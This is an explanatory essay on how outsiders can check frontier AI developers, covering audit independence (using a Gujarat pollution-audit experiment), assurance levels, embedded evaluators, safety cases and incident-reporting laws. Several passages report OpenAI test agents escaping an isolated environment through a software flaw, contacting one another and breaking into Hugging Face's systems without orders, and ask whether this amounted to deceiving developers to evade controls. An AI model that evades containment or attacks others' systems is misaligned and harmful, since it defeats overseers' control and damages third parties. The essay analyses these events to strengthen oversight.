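They also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, to check how honest the auditors there were. The auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

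The table covers all the pollutants.

| Share of readings within the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, at most about two-thirds of the readings that auditors reported as clean were actually clean, but the share could be as high as nine in ten under the new rules.

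Some of the original gap may have arisen because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, whereas the repeat checks were a surprise. But this was true under both sets of rules, so it can't explain why the gap shrank. The new rules also didn't just attract more honest auditors, because the same audit firms reported differently depending on which rules applied at the plant.

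Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the analysis caps the most extreme readings. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was only slightly over. Honest audits therefore changed conduct mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

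### What this implies for auditors of AI developers

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. With repeat checks alone, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, because plants could choose whom to hire. An auditor who was only paid more could take the money and keep inventing figures. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

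The clearest lesson for AI developers is that certificates and professional rules are a poor substitute for an auditor's independence. If a developer can replace its auditor, we should expect the auditor to judge borderline findings generously, even if it never invents anything. Paying auditors from a central fund would remove only part of this pressure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators also need the developer's cooperation to see its next model, so even an evaluator that accepts no payment may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

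An industry levy paid to a body that assigns the auditors would come closest to the Gujarat system. Brundage and colleagues discuss levies, payment by insurers and pools run by regulators, but they don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

The analogy is weak in two ways. First, pollution can be measured against a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement a week later. Many tests of an AI model can also be rerun, but no instrument measures whether managers would delay a profitable release. Second, Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing similar work, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. A randomly assigned auditor might therefore often not understand the system.

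AI auditors are also likely to make different errors. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often didn't, whereas AI auditors may look for the wrong thing in good faith because nobody fully understands how AI models fail. Changing who pays them won't fix that. Most outside checks of AI developers are also voluntary, while Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down.

### Reviewing a developer against its own framework

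A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its own safety framework says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and how the developer carries it out are good enough. If a framework promises tests every six months, a compliance reviewer looks for the dates of the tests, while an adequacy reviewer asks whether a dangerous ability could appear within six months.

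Reviewers can read organisation charts and published policies, or go further and read internal reports, interview staff and inspect the company's technical systems. Homewood and colleagues outline a minimal review in which one of the big accounting firms reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company announces only that a review took place. In their most comprehensive version, AI specialists join the accountants, and the team uses all these sources and checks a detailed list of controls. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

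After either version, a company could truthfully say that it had undergone an independent review. A rater who gives credit for having a review would make the same mistake as one who gives credit for having a hotline.

Accounting firms have long experience of checking compliance but know little about advanced AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR understand the technology but have little experience of compliance work. It makes sense for them to work together, although this can make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. Any reviewer may want to keep its client, especially if it also sells that client other services.

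Vague promises cause a different problem. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as speculative, so a reviewer would have had to interpret them before checking whether the company had respected them. Homewood and colleagues note that a reviewer might report that it can't tell whether a company has met a requirement. That finding would be useful because it would show outsiders which promises are too vague to check.

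Interviews can fail because employees hold back. They may fear retaliation, or worry that speaking to a reviewer breaches a confidentiality agreement. At a company whose value would rise with the next release, staff may also have a shared financial interest in not saying anything that could delay it. Private interviews and anonymous surveys make employees less afraid to speak, but do less to counter that financial interest.

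Research suggests that people work more carefully when they expect an audit, and this is the main reason to think that reviews would improve compliance. However, that research comes from other fields, and reviews also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies over two decades.

### How deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very rough.

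| Level | What auditors see | What they can find | What they would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | The model through an ordinary connection, plus a few internal documents, usually for weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Part of the model's inner workings, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews, for months | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
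| 3. High | Everything relevant, over several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Everything, with several teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

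No one had achieved more than the first level when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for advanced AI and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. They think the two highest levels are not yet technically feasible.

Auditors at the first level take the company's statements largely at face value, so they can't detect decoupling. They might establish that a model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they would need at least the second level to learn whether managers follow the release procedure. At that level, they can compare what the procedure requires with records of managers' decisions.

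A higher level means that a company has been audited more thoroughly, not that it is safer. No one has been able to test whether higher levels lead to fewer incidents. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as practical knowledge.

Audits also go out of date quickly, because a developer may change a model or its safeguards within days of the auditors' visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This rule is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the change, and auditors who have left rely on the company to tell them.

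### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers all the models it uses internally. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the July breach supports it.

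In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six-person team has a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customers' data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, as a rule, the design of the models.

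METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly, but it can't reveal what the passages contained.

These are strong terms on publication. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, which no plant could do under the new rules in Gujarat. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

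Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks weaker. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The payment resembles Gujarat's old system, and Accenture also has the joint business to protect, though there is no evidence that it has softened a finding. Anthropic has also discussed trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

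OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, a later and looser promise, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access, so it is too early to call the pledge broken, but a rater should still record it as unfulfilled.

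OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

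Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, the dispute could harm the evaluations. An embedded evaluator learns a lot from employees who mention what the documents leave out, and employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less. A clear written rule that protects contact with evaluators would help. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague.

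Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators who work in a company's office for a year may also start to share its assumptions. The most convincing sign of success would be a published finding that embarrassed the company or delayed a model's release.

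### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe. Suppose a developer wants to test how well its agents can hack. With a checklist, it might tick three boxes to confirm that the test environment is isolated, that someone monitors it and that there is an emergency plan.

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why these measures are enough. It might argue that the environment has no route to the internet, that an alarm would go off within five minutes if an agent found one anyway, and that staff would then stop the test before the agent could do serious harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Hired hackers could try to break out of the environment, and a drill could measure how long staff take to react to the alarm at night.

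The argument also lets readers see its assumptions. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A case that assumed there were no such flaws would have been wrong, but a sceptical reader could have spotted the assumption and asked what would happen if it failed. A tick next to "isolated environment" doesn't state any assumption for the reader to question.

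Safety cases are therefore a natural starting point for outside evaluators. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors at the second level would check most or all parts of a company's safety cases.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Requiring them during training makes sense because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The requirement's effect would depend on who could reject a safety case. If the developer wrote and approved the case itself and then continued training, the requirement might mainly add documentation.

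Safety cases can become paperwork even where lives depend on them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as an exercise in producing documents.

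AI developers could easily make a similar mistake, particularly if a team has to finish the case by the date training is due to resume. An outsider could ask how many cases the company has rejected, and whether any of them led it to change its plans. If the company approved forty cases in a row without any changes, the reviewers probably weren't trying very hard to find faults, though the plans could have been excellent.

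### Reporting incidents and near misses

Audits and safety cases still mostly concern what a company does to prevent harm. Incident reports can provide data on outcomes, and near-miss reports provide more, because near misses are more common than disasters.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers deception by a model, under several conditions.

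OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met all the conditions for deception.

| Condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguably. The agents bypassed restrictions, but may not have tried to hide it |
| This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour | Arguably. The test was about hacking, but not about attacking a real company |
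| It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Doubtful. The damage was limited and nobody was hurt |

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report. They wrote in July, before METR reported that the supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another. METR's finding makes it more plausible that the agents evaded controls, though evading a control isn't necessarily deception. One could also argue that agents attacking a stranger's systems without orders are the kind of evidence of increased risk that the law was meant to cover. But a company that wanted to stay silent would have had a respectable legal argument.

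The definition is also circular in practice, because a regulator often can't judge whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about catastrophic risk, without the details that a report would contain. Even when the laws require a report, it can consist of little more than a date and a short summary.

To learn anything about a company's safety processes from an incident during a test, a regulator would need to know how long the company took to notice the incident, whether there had been earlier warnings and how well the company had secured the test. Knowing how many similar tests had ended without trouble would also help.

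Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring companies to report unexpected or revealing events even if they harmed nobody. They suggest letting companies pool and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems aren't put at a disadvantage. They also warn against tying the duty to report to a company's own risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, because a company could then easily avoid reporting by assessing less.

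The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Mills reports that the Trump administration's framework for overseeing advanced models before release has no process for reporting incidents publicly. The White House did not let company representatives photograph the document.

Even if there were more reports, they would be hard to compare. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of ten incidents from the same written reports. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but a ranking of developers by their number of "serious" incidents could depend heavily on who did the rating. The two reviewers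 agreed on every rating after discussing their differences, so a panel might do better than a single rater.

### Penalties, audits and voluntary promises

Governments and companies have also tried to make developers keep their promises, with varying legal force.

| Measure | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Penalties for breaking one's own framework | In force since January 2026 |
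| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits | State law |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent outside evaluations | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for those who comply |
| White House accord | Partnership with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

The California penalties give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less or more vaguely. Penalties for broken promises therefore work best alongside rules about what a framework must contain.

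Whether annual audits work will depend partly on who appoints the auditor. If the developer does, the auditor may report too favourably, as auditors in Gujarat did when the plants they audited chose and paid them. A public body could help by sometimes repeating randomly chosen parts of the audit without notice, much as California's workplace-safety regulator chose some employers at random to inspect.

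Companies that sign and follow the EU code are presumed to comply with the AI Act. The code requires outside evaluations, but only if companies can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many developers had signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The White House accord, which several leading developers signed in September 2026, leaves even more for the companies to decide. It is hard to say what would count as breaking a promise to work with an outside auditor if the company chooses what the auditor may examine.

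### The evidence for one commitment

Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees promises that staff can report safety concerns. An outsider would need several kinds of evidence to check whether they can. The results in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Covers skipped safety tests and allows reports to regulators | Whether anyone follows it |
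| Anonymous survey | 85% know how to report. In the past year 60 people saw a safety problem, and 20 of them told nobody | Whether the people who didn't answer are more afraid |
| Test reports | 11 of 12 got a reply within a week, but only 6 reached someone who could delay a release | How managers treat a real report that costs money |
| Case outcomes | Staff filed 24 reports. The company investigated 15 properly and changed a decision in 5 cases | What happened to concerns that nobody reported |
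| Retaliation record | 4 of the 18 people who gave their names left within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues | Why they left |

In this company's survey, a third of the people who saw a problem kept quiet. A rater who looked only at the policy and the share of staff who know about it would miss this and give the company a high mark. The survey should include a question about why people kept quiet, because the company would need a different remedy if most feared for their jobs than if most thought someone else had already reported the problem.

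Soltes's test inquiries showed whether companies would reply. A test report at an AI developer should go further and describe something that would matter if true, such as a team skipping a required test before a release. A board committee could approve the exercise in advance without telling the people who run the reporting channel. The tester would have to reveal the exercise before investigators accused anybody. In the example, the channel answers quickly, but half the reports never reach anyone with the power to act.

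To assess case outcomes, an outside reviewer should choose which files to read, since the company would offer its best ones. Some concerns turn out to be mistaken, so the reviewer shouldn't expect every report to change a decision. The reviewer should check whether the investigators interviewed the right people, looked at the evidence, and could go against the manager who wanted the release.

The four departures are harder to interpret. At the usual rate, about two of the 18 would have left anyway, and four or more would leave by chance about one time in ten. The figure doesn't prove retaliation, but it is a reason to look into the four cases. Averaging it with the other results would be a mistake, because a single confirmed case of retaliation can lead the whole staff to ignore the policy.

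The reviewer would need to know the reason the company gave for each departure and when managers first raised it. If the company says that someone broke a confidentiality rule, as OpenAI did in October, the most useful comparison is with employees who broke the same rule but had not reported anything. If they got a warning while the person who raised a safety concern lost her job, the policy did not protect her in practice.
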